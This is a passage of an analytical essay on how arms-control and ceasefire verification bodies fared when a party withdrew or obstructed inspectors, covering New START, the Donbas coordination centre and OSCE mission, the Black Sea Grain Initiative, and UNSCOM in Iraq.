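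The United States declined to renew the pause in June 2022 and gave notice of an inspection in August. Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection. Both sides had accepted the pause for good reasons, but now Russia alone was refusing inspections, and it had not had to turn away a team already on its way. No American inspector had visited a Russian base for more than two years, so Russia only had to prevent visits from resuming, which was easier than stopping regular inspections would have been.

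The Cairo session in November was supposed to deal with this problem. Its cancellation left the parties without a forum for the complaint about inspections and Russia's own complaint about access for its inspectors. *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos 2022) reports that Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, cited technical grievances as well as the war, and said that arms control was not "immune" to world events. The treaty required a session within 45 days of the date requested but set no penalty for missing that deadline, which passed in mid-January 2023.

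On 31 January the State Department issued its noncompliance finding. A senior official said that Russia could easily remedy both breaches by admitting inspectors and attending a meeting of the treaty commission, the Arms Control Association reported. Instead, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced on 8 February that any concession would be inappropriate until Washington gave up its "hostile policy", and on 21 February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. His terms for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring the British and French nuclear forces into arms-control talks (Bugos, 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*).

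The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute notes that both governments professed commitment to the treaty's limits until the United States found Russia in noncompliance. The finding may have given Russia an occasion to go further, but Russia had already stopped inspections and abandoned the commission by then, and saying nothing would have meant treating both as acceptable. The finding also gave the United States a formal basis for its later countermeasures.

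In March, Washington proposed an emergency session of the commission, but Russia promptly refused, citing the suspension. The refusal also ended the exchange of telemetry from missile tests, because the two sides had to agree in the commission each year on how many launches to cover. Russia could therefore stop the exchange by staying away, without formally withholding anything. The commissioners had earlier moved the deadline for that annual discussion from 65 days into the year to 120.

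Washington's countermeasures, which began that month, were selective. The U.S. State Department withheld the full database from Russia but published the American totals in May. It also continued to notify Russia of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements of 1988 and 1989, and Russia had promised to keep reporting launches under the 1988 agreement. These notices help prevent a test from being mistaken for an attack, so both governments had reason to send them whatever they thought of New START, and neither needed the commission's approval.

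### Russia's complaints and the American replies

Russia complained that American sanctions and travel restrictions would allow the United States to inspect sites in Russia but prevent Russia from inspecting sites in the United States. The US State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) answered that Russian inspectors already had visas, their aircraft had usable routes and they could also take commercial flights.

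Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, but Russia could have tested the American one by announcing an inspection. According to the State Department, Russia had not done so since 25 February 2020. If the United States had then refused a visa or a landing permit, Russia would have had a documented breach to bring to the commission. Its failure to try makes its complaint look more like a pretext, though some travel difficulties may have been real. On 1 June 2023 the United States revoked the inspectors' visas and their aircraft's standing clearances as a countermeasure. This did shut Russian inspectors out, and restarting inspections would then require action by both governments.

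Russia's complaint about converted launchers was older and more substantial. To get under the treaty's caps, the United States had altered 41 B-52H bombers and 56 launch tubes on its Trident submarines so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Russia objected in February 2018 that it could not confirm the results. In March 2023 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed. If the converted items still counted, it would be 97 over the cap, so Russia could accuse it of breaking the treaty's central limits and not just its procedures.

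The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* describes Russia's concern that the United States could return converted launchers to nuclear use, and notes that the treaty did not require irreversible conversion. The State Department answered that it had demonstrated the conversion procedures to Russia and that Russian inspectors could examine the converted items. It also said that it had done more than the treaty required and that the two sides had reached an understanding on additional voluntary measures.

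Russia had a reasonable technical concern, and the commission was dealing with it. But Russia had inspected American bases for two years after raising the concern publicly, until the pandemic, so the concern does not explain why Russia stopped cooperating in 2022. Russia also made a solution less likely by refusing to attend the commission. The State Department said every topic Russia had asked to discuss was on the Cairo agenda.

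Russia's most important complaint was about Ukraine. The Kremlin alleged that Ukraine had tried to strike Russian nuclear bases with American help, and called it "insane" to expect American inspectors to visit the same bases. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports both this complaint and the American reply that the war did not excuse Russia from its obligations.

The Russian objection is stronger politically than practically. A government at war would not want to host officers from its enemy's main supplier, but New START already gave each side coordinates and diagrams of the other's bases, so a visit to count warheads would have added little that was useful for targeting. The treaty also let a host interrupt an inspection for safety reasons and allowed cancellation in circumstances beyond either side's control. Russia could have used those clauses for a base under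 attack and kept its other bases open to inspection.

The commission could not grant Putin's conditions for returning. Its American members could offer another look at a Trident launch tube, but they had no power to cut off arms to Ukraine or commit Britain and France to negotiations. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought Russia was probably trying to use the treaty as leverage over American support for Kyiv. Andrey Baklitskiy, another arms-control specialist, described the suspension as a political decision resulting from bad relations. Both explanations fit the order of events better than the idea that a technical dispute had escalated.

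### Counting warheads without inspections

Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, gave 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the cap. Even a small increase could put Russia over the limit, so American estimates had little room for error. A single submarine can shift the total by dozens, because its warheads leave the count when its missiles are removed for long-term maintenance and return when the missiles are reloaded.

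The American judgements grew more cautious each year. In January 2023 the State Department thought Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022, but said it could not confirm compliance throughout the year. It called this a concern rather than a third finding of noncompliance. Later in 2023, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, it reported no significant activity above the limits up to 1 July, but warned that its confidence would "diminish over time" if verification did not resume. In its annual report of January 2024, the department concluded that Russia "likely did not exceed" the warhead limit in 2023, according to Arms Control Association's *United States Issues Report on Russian Compliance with New START*.

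A year later, the US State Department no longer gave even that qualified reassurance. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), it had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty limits in 2024. But it judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead cap for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It called this a serious compliance concern.

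The difference between the two judgements shows how much national technical means could detect without Russian help. Building silos, deploying additional submarines or loading extra warheads across much of the force involves a great deal of activity, some of it in the open, while putting a few more warheads on existing missiles involves much less. The report says that the declarations, notifications and inspections had supplied information that national technical means could not. Without a declared total, the United States had no current baseline, and without the notifications it had a harder time telling which missiles had entered or left service. The loss of inspections meant that it could not open any missile to check, so Russia no longer risked being caught with a false number.

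None of this is evidence that Russia added warheads. The public report bases its concern on the last declared figure and the loss of data, with further detail in a classified annex. According to the report, even restoring inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number. In December 2024 Russia reaffirmed that it was keeping to the limits, but it declined to discuss American doubts or supply information that might ease them. Russia could have responded this way whether or not it was complying.

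The State Department still concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American security. A few extra warheads would matter little given the size of both arsenals. The greater harm was that planners on both sides had to allow for more uncertainty, which over time gives each side a reason to keep more weapons in reserve.

### Expiry and the Shenzhen declaration

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had already used the only extension it allowed, for five years, in 2021. The treaty's commission ended with it, as did the ban on interfering with the satellites each side used for verification. The Korean armistice has no end date, which is one reason its half-empty commissions survive. Under New START, Russia only had to wait three years after suspending its participation for its duty to cooperate to end.

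Putin had offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits after it expired, to allow time for talks. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the disarmament advocate Daryl Kimball, criticises President Donald Trump for turning the offer down and for letting the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor. Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China. Accepting Putin's offer would have kept agreed limits in place, which has some value as a benchmark, but it would not by itself have restored the declarations or inspections needed to check them.

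On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met for eighty minutes in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration repeated the formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the declaration set out no steps towards limits on arsenals. It also contained no verification measures, and without limits inspectors had nothing yet to verify.

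The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China start by agreeing to announce missile launches in advance. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia, and China voluntarily warned the United States and others before missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Launch notices are also easy to check, since other countries can often detect the launch. The paper also raises the more ambitious possibility of a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, but warns that the cap could become unstable without formal verification. A cap on launchers would at least be easier to monitor from space than New START's cap on warheads.

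Even the dialogue promised in the Shenzhen declaration could stop at any time. The United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia abandoned the New START commission the same year. China declined to continue nuclear talks with the United States after a meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. When Russia stayed away from the New START commission, the United States could at least cite a written duty to meet twice a year, whereas the Shenzhen declaration set no such schedule.

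## Ukraine: joint centres after Russia withdrew its staff

Russia twice stopped taking part in centres where its staff worked beside Ukrainians. In 2017 it withdrew its officers from the centre in the Donbas, and in 2022 it suspended its participation in the centre in Istanbul, though its staff stayed in the building. The New START commission could not meet without its Russian delegates, but European monitors in the Donbas, and Turkish and UN inspectors in Istanbul, were nearby and could take over some of the centres' work.

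### The duty room in the Donbas

The Joint Centre for Control and Coordination opened in September 2014, soon after the first Minsk agreements declared a ceasefire between Ukraine and the Russian-backed separatists who held part of eastern Ukraine's Donbas region. By 2017 its headquarters were in a health resort at Soledar, on the Ukrainian side of the front. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Withdrawal syndrome*, a Ukrainian account, describes a room there in which three Ukrainian and three Russian servicemen took calls round the clock. The Ukrainians had telephone lines to their army's units, and the Russians to the separatists' positions. When one side reported shelling, officers from the other rang the place where the fire seemed to come from and tried to stop it. A Ukrainian general who had led his country's officers at the centre claimed in 2016 that it stopped up to 70 per cent of attacks.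 He was judging his own work, and some of those attacks might have stopped anyway.

The centre also arranged truces for repairs. If shelling broke a water main that crossed the front, a request went to the centre. When the Ukrainian and Russian officers both approved it, they guaranteed a temporary ceasefire in the area and told the unarmed civilian monitors that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states, had kept in Ukraine since March 2014. An OSCE patrol and a joint Ukrainian–Russian patrol then stayed at the site while the engineers worked.

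The monitors also relied on the centre's officers to tell them which roads were safe before a patrol. The parties had agreed that the centre should coordinate mine clearance and help when armed men turned monitors back.

The joint centre was better at arranging repairs than at securing access for monitors. The OSCE reported that on 14 December 2017 its monitors watched four workers mend eight damaged sections of a power line at Avdiivka, a repair the centre had coordinated, and saw lights on in the town that afternoon. But separatist forces still frequently kept monitors away from the Russian border, citing orders. In Dokuchaievsk, a Russian officer from the centre passed his phone to a monitor so that a woman from the "local administration" could forbid the OSCE to give residents any materials without separatist permission.

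### Why the Russian officers left

That same day, the Ukrainian side showed the monitors a letter in which Russia's defence ministry announced it would withdraw its officers. All 75 left on 19 December. The Russian foreign ministry accused Ukraine of creating a tense "moral, psychological situation" and restricting its officers' access to the front, according to Concorde Capital's *Russia withdraws officers from Donbas ceasefire coordination centre* (2017). The ministry also objected to a Ukrainian rule, due to start on 1 January 2018, that would require fingerprints at the border. Russia said its law on military personnel did not allow this.

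The complaints had some basis. Armed Ukrainian guards escorted the unarmed Russians even to the shop and the gym, and an alleged internal order limited their smoking breaks to ten minutes. But Ukraine could hardly let officers of a hostile army move freely near its front line. The two governments had also never agreed on the officers' role. The mission's head, Lieutenant General Sergei Kostarev, said in Interfax's *Russian mission to JCCC had practically no access to contact line* that they had come at the request of Ukraine's chief of staff to help settle an "intra-Ukrainian conflict". That would make Russia a mediator, whereas Ukraine considered it a party to the war.

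Ukrainian officials suspected that Russia wanted to force Kyiv to deal directly with the separatists. On 18 December, OSCE monitors called the centre's duty phones in two separatist-held towns, and members of a separatist "ministry of emergency situations" answered, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE confirms withdrawal of Russian officers from JCCC*. Both separatist "republics" then announced their own representatives. This fits the Ukrainian suspicion but doesn't prove it, because someone had to answer the phones whatever Russia's motive was.

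Russia's conditions for returning included an approved statute for the centre, a legal status for its officers and security guarantees. Russia and Ukraine could have negotiated all of these, and Germany and France planned to mediate, but the Russian officers never returned.

### What others could take over

After the withdrawal, the centre could advise OSCE patrols only about roads in government-held territory. The remaining Ukrainian officers could speak only for their own army, much like the members left on Korea's half-staffed commissions. President Petro Poroshenko proposed adding German and French officers. The Russians had been useful because separatist commanders listened to them. German and French officers could have staffed the centre, but separatist gunners had no reason to obey them.

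Each side blamed the other for heavier fighting after the withdrawal. The OSCE's chief monitor reported a surge in attacks between 11 and 17 December, before the officers left, but Ukraine Crisis Media Center treats it as a consequence of the withdrawal. Russia's envoy to the OSCE said that Ukraine had used the officers' departure as a pretext for more shelling (TASS's *Kiev uses withdrawal of Russian monitors as pretext to shell Donbass*). Neither claim shows that the withdrawal caused more fighting.

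Ukraine's envoy to the Minsk security talks had warned that repairs would become hard to arrange, but they continued. In 2021 the OSCE monitors helped arrange nearly 400 local truces for work on water, gas and electricity networks, according to the OSCE's *Chairman-in-Office and Secretary General expressed regret that no consensus reached on extension* (2022). The monitors had thus taken over much of the centre's civilian work, though they still needed both armies to hold their fire.

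### The renewal vote that ended the OSCE mission

The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission had 1,291 staff at the last count, far more than the joint centre ever had. But its mandate lasted only a year at a time, and renewal required a consensus of all 57 states, including Russia. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after its full-scale invasion, Russia refused to join that consensus, and the mandate expired at midnight (Stephanie Liechtenstein, *Russia blocks mandate extension of OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine*, 2022).

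Russia's refusal to extend the mission's mandate had a limited immediate effect because the OSCE had already evacuated most of its international monitors when the invasion began. The refusal mainly stopped them from going back. Norway pointed out in *On the extension of the mandate of the Special Monitoring Mission* (2022) that a new mandate would have let the mission resume its work once security improved. Ukraine, the host country, and most other members wanted the mission to stay, but Russia could block the extension because OSCE decisions require consensus. The OSCE announced on 28 April that it would close the mission.

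*The release of OSCE SMM staff members is a prerequisite*, by the Ukrainian human rights organisation ZMINA, names three mission staff whom the authorities in occupied Luhansk and Donetsk detained in 2022 despite their immunity. Any future monitoring mission will have to recruit people who know about these detentions.

### How the Istanbul centre inspected a ship

On 22 July 2022, less than four months after Russia ended the OSCE mandate, Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye signed the Black Sea Grain Initiative, with the UN as a witness. The invasion had halted merchant shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports, and the initiative allowed ships to carry food and fertiliser from Odesa, Chornomorsk and Yuzhny (Pivdennyi in Ukrainian) through a protected corridor. Russia and Ukraine both joined the new Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul, which ran the scheme and inspected ships to assure Russia that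 they carried no weapons.

To register a ship, Ukraine's port authority sent the centre an application, which all the parties had to accept. The ship then anchored near Istanbul, where a team of Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors boarded it, checked its papers and looked for unauthorised cargo or people. If every party cleared the ship, it could enter the corridor on a schedule the centre had approved, reporting its position every two hours. After loading in Ukraine, it returned to Istanbul for a second inspection, and every party had to clear it again before it could deliver its cargo. The parties also had to agree on the pace of the whole operation, according to Global Issues' *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* (2023).

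Delays often had innocent causes. The United Nations (2022) reported that the centre had completed 503 inspections by 6 October 2022, but that more than 50 times inspectors could not finish at the first attempt because the ship was not ready. Some ships lacked up-to-date documents or proper testing equipment, and others had not followed the rules on fumigating their grain. Loaded ships were waiting an average of nine days. Amir Abdulla, the UN coordinator, blamed rising exports as well as unready ships. Lincoln Daily News' *Ukraine grain backlog prompts U.N. call for faster ship checks* reported that he wanted to double the number of teams from four to eight but needed Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye to agree. Ukraine's foreign ministry accused the Russian inspectors of deliberately prolonging inspections from 14 October. Outsiders could not easily test this accusation because inspections could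 be slow for so many ordinary reasons.

### Four days without Russian inspectors

Russia suspended its participation on 29 October after an attack on its Black Sea Fleet, which it blamed on Ukraine. The next day, its delegates told a meeting of the centre that the suspension was indefinite, but offered to cooperate remotely on urgent decisions. The United Nations (2022) set out a plan for Turkish and UN staff to form ten inspection teams and check 40 outbound ships on 31 October. Ukraine agreed to the plan, and the UN informed Russia of it.

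The substitutes did better than planned. They completed 46 inspections on 31 October and 36 on 1 November, according to UN News' *Black Sea grain deal shipments on hold Wednesday, following Russia suspension*. The joint teams had averaged 10.6 a day in October, their busiest month, usually with four or five teams. Having twice as many teams would account for only about a third of the improvement. The substitutes also worked without Russian or Ukrainian colleagues who might have objected, and checked only outbound ships. Their speed does not prove they were as thorough. Still, 82 inspections in two days greatly shortened a queue that had stood at 97 loaded ships.

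Getting ships through the corridor was harder. Fourteen used it on 31 October, but only three did on 1 November. Russia's defence ministry called the traffic "unacceptable", and its ambassador told the Security Council that the agreement could not continue without Russia. Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN then agreed to move no ships on 2 November. UN and Turkish inspectors could certify a ship's cargo, but they could not guarantee its crew's safety from Russian forces.

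The UN called the inspections and sailings "a temporary and extraordinary measure" and promised to share every inspection report with the Russian and Ukrainian delegations. Russia's staff had stayed at the centre in Istanbul, so Russia could still follow events there and easily return to the scheme.

Russia returned on 2 November, saying it had received written guarantees that Ukraine would not use the corridor or the ports for military operations. Ukraine said it had promised nothing beyond the original agreement (RFE/RL's *'Position Of Strength, Not Concession' Prompted Moscow's Return To Grain Deal*). If so, Russia gained little from the suspension except a restatement of the rules. The substitutes may have helped bring Russia back by showing that ships could move without its inspectors, but Turkish and UN diplomats were also pressing Russia to return, and it is hard to tell how much each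 contributed.

### Slowing the work from inside

Russian inspectors had returned to work, but inspections were slower than before. For 18 November 2022 the centre planned three inspection teams, down from five in late October, and in the first three months of 2023 it completed between five and six inspections a day. Shippers partly made up for this with larger cargoes. In March 2023, 88 departing ships carried 3.9 million tonnes, about as much as 178 ships had carried in September 2022.

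Monthly figures from the United Nations (2023) and a later update (United Nations, 2023) show that the decline after March was worse. The numbers of departing ships are sums of the UN's figures for the three ports.

| Month | Inspections completed per day | Ships leaving the three ports | Of which from Yuzhny | Exports, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 10.6 | 180 | 51 | 4.2 |
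| January 2023 | 5.6 | 78 | 26 | 3.0 |
| February 2023 | 5.3 | 83 | 27 | 3.4 |
| March 2023 | 5.6 | 88 | 31 | 3.9 |
| April 2023 | 4.0 | 64 | 19 | 2.8 |
| May 2023 | 3.1 | 33 | 3 | 1.3 |
| June 2023 | 2.0 | 38 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1–14 July 2023 | 0.8 | 7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Larger ships could not help if the centre refused to register them. After 29 April no ship could go to Yuzhny, which had handled more than a third of exports. In late May the centre cut its inspection teams from three to two. It carried out no inspections from 1 to 4 June because the parties could not agree on which ships to inspect. On eight days in the first half of June they could not all agree to register new ships. The average inspection time rose from 2 hours 12 minutes in February to 4 hours 12 minutes in July. The centre approved no new ships after 27 June.

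The UN usually wrote of "the parties" without saying which one had objected. It did name Russia on 1 June, when it reported that Russia had told the centre it would limit registrations at Yuzhny for as long as no ammonia was exported (United Nations, 2023). Russia probably caused most of the other delays too, since Ukraine had little reason to obstruct its own exports, but the monthly totals don't show who held up a particular ship.

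When the Russian inspectors stopped work in October 2022, Turkish and UN staff could do the job until they came back. Replacing staff could not solve the problem in 2023, because the Russians were still taking part but Russia was withholding the consent that the agreement required. Sending out ships that Russia had refused would have meant overruling a participating party and then asking crews to sail past its navy. The UN published the figures, made practical suggestions and appealed to all sides.

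### Russia's complaints about its own exports

Alongside the grain agreement, Russia had signed a memorandum with the UN on exports of Russian food and fertiliser. Russia complained that Western sanctions on payments, insurance and shipping still obstructed those exports, even though food and fertiliser were officially exempt, and it wanted the UN to do more to help. UN officials could ask Western governments and banks to help but could not order them to.

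The dispute over ammonia, an ingredient of fertiliser, was more specific. The war had stopped the flow of ammonia through a pipeline from Togliatti in Russia to the port of Yuzhny. The grain agreement expressly covered ammonia, but none had been shipped, so Russia had a fair complaint about the results. That did not justify closing Yuzhny to grain ships, and the UN asked for "unconditional access" to all three ports. Reports on 5 June that the pipeline had been damaged made a quick settlement less likely.

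Russia also had more leverage inside the centre than Ukraine. Ukrainian exports had to pass through joint inspections and Russian exports did not, so Ukraine could not retaliate by delaying Russian shipments. In June a Russian deputy foreign minister said that Russia's pact with the UN would remain in force even if the grain agreement ended (The National, *Problems with Black Sea grain deal leads to drop*, 2023). Russia evidently did not expect to lose the UN's help by leaving.

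Like the OSCE mission, the grain agreement depended on regular renewals. The parties had extended it for 120 days in November 2022, but in May 2023 Russia committed to only 60 more days. On 17 July, the day that extension ran out, Russia told the centre by letter that it was ending its participation. Ships had carried 32.8 million tonnes of food under the agreement. One ship was still loading in Odesa two days before the end, and 29 others in Turkish waters had applied to join.

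Ukraine then opened its own route, which took ships from its ports into Bulgarian, Romanian and Turkish waters. The route did not need Russian inspectors or consent, because Ukraine protected the ships itself. *How Ukraine secured passage for grain in the Black Sea*, published by the Ukrainian state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the cargo handled in 2024 at just under 100 million tonnes. That total includes goods other than food, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

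## Iraq: inspectors obstructed under Security Council orders

Russia could halt the Black Sea grain inspections because the agreement required its consent at every step. Iraq had no right to block the UN inspectors who arrived in 1991, but it obstructed them for most of the next seven years.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, which Iraq accepted three days later. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction and any ballistic missile with a range over 150 kilometres, and declare within 15 days what it had and where.

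The IAEA handled Iraq's nuclear programme, and a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the other banned weapons programmes. The Washington Institute says UNSCOM had two tasks: to get rid of the banned items, and then to monitor Iraq to stop it replacing them. The Council would lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports only when it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq also faced the threat of air strikes, because the Council had acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it authorise force.

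UNSCOM's powers went well beyond those of inspectors under an ordinary treaty. Its teams could enter any site without delay and stop vehicles on the road, and UNSCOM alone decided what Iraq had to destroy. Iraq had to accept any inspectors UNSCOM chose. Governments lent most of them and usually kept paying them. This gave UNSCOM weapons specialists whom the UN did not employ, but many of them would return to defence ministries and intelligence agencies.

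Iraq called the long-term monitoring plan unlawful for two years and accepted it only in November 1993. From 1994, teams based in Baghdad visited factories and laboratories that could return to weapons work. Cameras sent pictures to a monitoring centre in the capital, sensors sampled the air at chemical plants, and inspectors tagged important machines. UNSCOM also flew helicopters and used an American U-2 reconnaissance plane.

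### Four days in a car park

In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. Three months later a team led by the IAEA's David Kay searched buildings in Baghdad and found a large quantity of papers on Iraq's efforts to build a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials took some of the papers back. When the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, the Iraqis would not let them leave with it, and the team spent four days in the car park. The United Nations chronology records that Iraq released the team with the papers after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement.

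Iraq gained more from delaying inspectors than from an outright ban. In July 1992 it kept an UNSCOM team out of the agriculture ministry, despite reliable information that the building held weapons archives. When the inspectors got in, the evidence suggested that someone had removed material while they waited. In January 1993 Iraq banned UNSCOM's aircraft, but lifted the ban after American, British and French air raids.

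The Council's reactions then grew milder. Saiontz notes in *A Chronology of Diminishing Response* that after 1993 the Council stopped declaring Iraq in "material breach", the phrase it had used before the raids. France, Russia and China increasingly wanted to ease the sanctions. In March 1996 Iraq held inspectors outside five sites for up to 17 hours, long enough to remove files, and the Council responded with a statement of concern.

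### What inspectors destroyed and what they could not account for

Despite the obstruction, UNSCOM eliminated most of the arsenal it could find. By its own count, it destroyed or supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union.

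Iraq hid its biological weapons programme longer than its other weapons programmes. It denied having one in 1991, admitted to "defensive" research in 1992 and, under pressure from UNSCOM's evidence, admitted to an offensive programme on 1 July 1995. It still denied having filled weapons with biological agents. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its latest declaration, admitted that it had filled weapons, and led inspectors to a chicken farm holding a large collection of documents that it claimed Kamel had hidden. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al-Hakam, the main biological weapons plant.

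Kamel also told UN interviewers in Jordan that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons. This was largely true, but the inspectors had little reason to trust a man who had spent four years deceiving them.

To check such claims, UNSCOM tried to draw up a balance sheet for each type of weapon. It added Iraq's imports and production, subtracted what Iraq had fired or destroyed, and tried to account for the remainder. This was almost impossible because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991 instead of letting inspectors watch, and it said that the records no longer existed.

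In July 1998 an inspector found a document at air force headquarters that listed the chemical bombs Iraq had used in the 1980s, but Iraqi officials took it away. Hans Blix, head of UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council in 2003 that the document indicated Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer bombs on Iran than it had declared. The 6,500 bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Iraq might have hidden them or just kept poor wartime records, and its refusal to return the document made the innocent explanation harder to accept.

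### American inspectors and presidential sites

By 1996 UNSCOM was investigating how Iraq hid evidence from inspectors, which meant inspecting the organisations that guarded Saddam Hussein. Iraq declared many of their buildings "sensitive", and UNSCOM agreed to special procedures for entering them. On 17 September 1997, inspectors waiting outside one such site filmed Iraqis moving files, burning papers and dumping the ash in a river.

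On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with UNSCOM's American staff and told them to leave. It expelled them on 13 November. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, withdrew most of the other inspectors because continuing without the Americans would have let Iraq choose who inspected it. Russia negotiated a settlement, and the full staff returned on 21 November.

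Iraq then refused access to a new category of eight "presidential" sites. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, sent surveyors to measure them and flew to Baghdad himself. Under the memorandum he signed on 23 February 1998, Iraq promised unrestricted access, and the UN promised to respect Iraq's "national security, sovereignty and dignity", according to UNSCOM. A special group under Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, would visit the eight sites.

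The group completed its first visits by 4 April. Iraq had been turning inspectors away from presidential sites since the previous autumn. A clean result therefore proved little, because Iraq had had about six months to remove anything incriminating. Access to other sites also improved, and in May Butler reported enough progress for the Council to lift a travel ban on Iraqi officials.

The improvement lasted until 5 August, when Iraq suspended cooperation with disarmament inspections. On 31 October it stopped the monitoring too. UNSCOM records that four days later Butler told the Council he could no longer offer "any level of assurance" that Iraq was complying. The Council unanimously condemned Iraq's decision as a "flagrant violation", and Butler withdrew his staff (United Nations (1998)). The United States and Britain prepared to attack, and Iraq backed down on 14 November. Disarmament Diplomacy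 reports that the two governments promised to strike without warning if Butler found Iraq breaking its word again.

After the inspectors had worked for a month, Annan forwarded two reports with different conclusions in *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998). The IAEA said that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed for its work, which included 28 inspections at sites it already knew and 11 at new ones. Butler acknowledged that most of UNSCOM's monitoring visits had gone smoothly but said that Iraq had not cooperated fully.

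One of Butler's minor complaints was that a chemical team could not look inside a site because it was a Friday, the Muslim day of rest. More seriously, Iraq answered only one of 12 requests for specific sets of documents, and the 64 pages it provided did not seem to contain what UNSCOM wanted. Iraq also blocked a search of a Ba'ath Party headquarters where UNSCOM had solid evidence that banned material was being kept, and it had cleared other buildings before inspectors arrived. Butler then cancelled some of the planned inspections.

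The two inspectorates had asked Iraq for different things. The IAEA was checking a nuclear programme it largely understood, while UNSCOM was searching party and security service offices for missing records. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, find it hard to say whether the inspectorates disagreed because Iraq was more open about nuclear matters or because they applied different standards of strictness.

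Annan suggested that the Council might give Iraq more time or go ahead with a full review of its disarmament. Butler withdrew his staff, and the United States and Britain began bombing on 16 December without waiting for the Council's decision. Over four days the two countries launched more than 425 cruise missiles and dropped about 600 bombs, according to CBW Events' *December 2018 selections* (2018).

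Iraq kept the inspectors out for nearly four years after the bombing. Koch and colleagues judge the operation counterproductive, which seems right. Threats of force had freed Kay's team in 1991 and brought the inspectors back in November 1998. Once the threat had been carried out, Iraq had less reason to readmit them, and UNSCOM lost its access, cameras and resident teams.

### Inspectors and spies

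In January 1998 Iraq stopped a team led by Scott Ritter, an American, and called him a spy. The Americans rejected the charge (Reuters, *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis*, 1998). But in January 1999 the Washington Post and the New York Times, citing American officials, reported that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM. In March the Post reported that American agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and used it to listen to Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM.

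UNSCOM had good reason to work with intelligence agencies, since it had no satellites or informants of its own. American information had led Kay to one of the buildings he searched in 1991. According to PBS, Ritter received an Israeli report in August 1995 that Iraq was trying to buy missile gyroscopes from a Russian company. That November, Jordan intercepted a large shipment of guidance parts bound for Iraq, and UNSCOM later pulled similar parts out of the Tigris.

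From 1996 UNSCOM ran its own eavesdropping operation, listening to Iraqi guards' radios during inspections to learn what they were moving and who gave the orders. Those guards also protected Saddam, so anyone who mapped the concealment network would learn a good deal about how to reach him. The United States had backed attempts to overthrow him. The military analyst William Arkin classed 49 of the 100 targets on the list for the December 1998 bombing as part of the regime itself, including palaces and secret police, and only 13 as connected with banned weapons.

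Iraq was shooting over inspectors' heads in June 1991, years before the reported American eavesdropping, so the spying cannot explain all of Iraq's obstruction. But the spying did give Iraq a legitimate complaint, which Iran later made about the IAEA, and it made UNSCOM difficult for other Council members to defend.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), with China, France and Russia abstaining. Governments had officially lent staff to UNSCOM and later taken them back. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees paid from a small share of the Iraqi oil revenue that the UN controlled, so they no longer depended on their home governments for a salary. An inspector could still secretly report to his own government. Blix, UNMOVIC's Swedish chairman, took tips from intelligence agencies but refused to trade information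 in return.

### The return of inspectors and the missing stockpiles

Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until 27 November 2002, when American troops were already gathering in the region. The Council had just given Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and had removed the special procedures for presidential sites. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. It found no stockpiles, even at places Western intelligence agencies had suggested, but it found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than 150 kilometres. Iraq destroyed about 70 of the missiles on Blix's orders.

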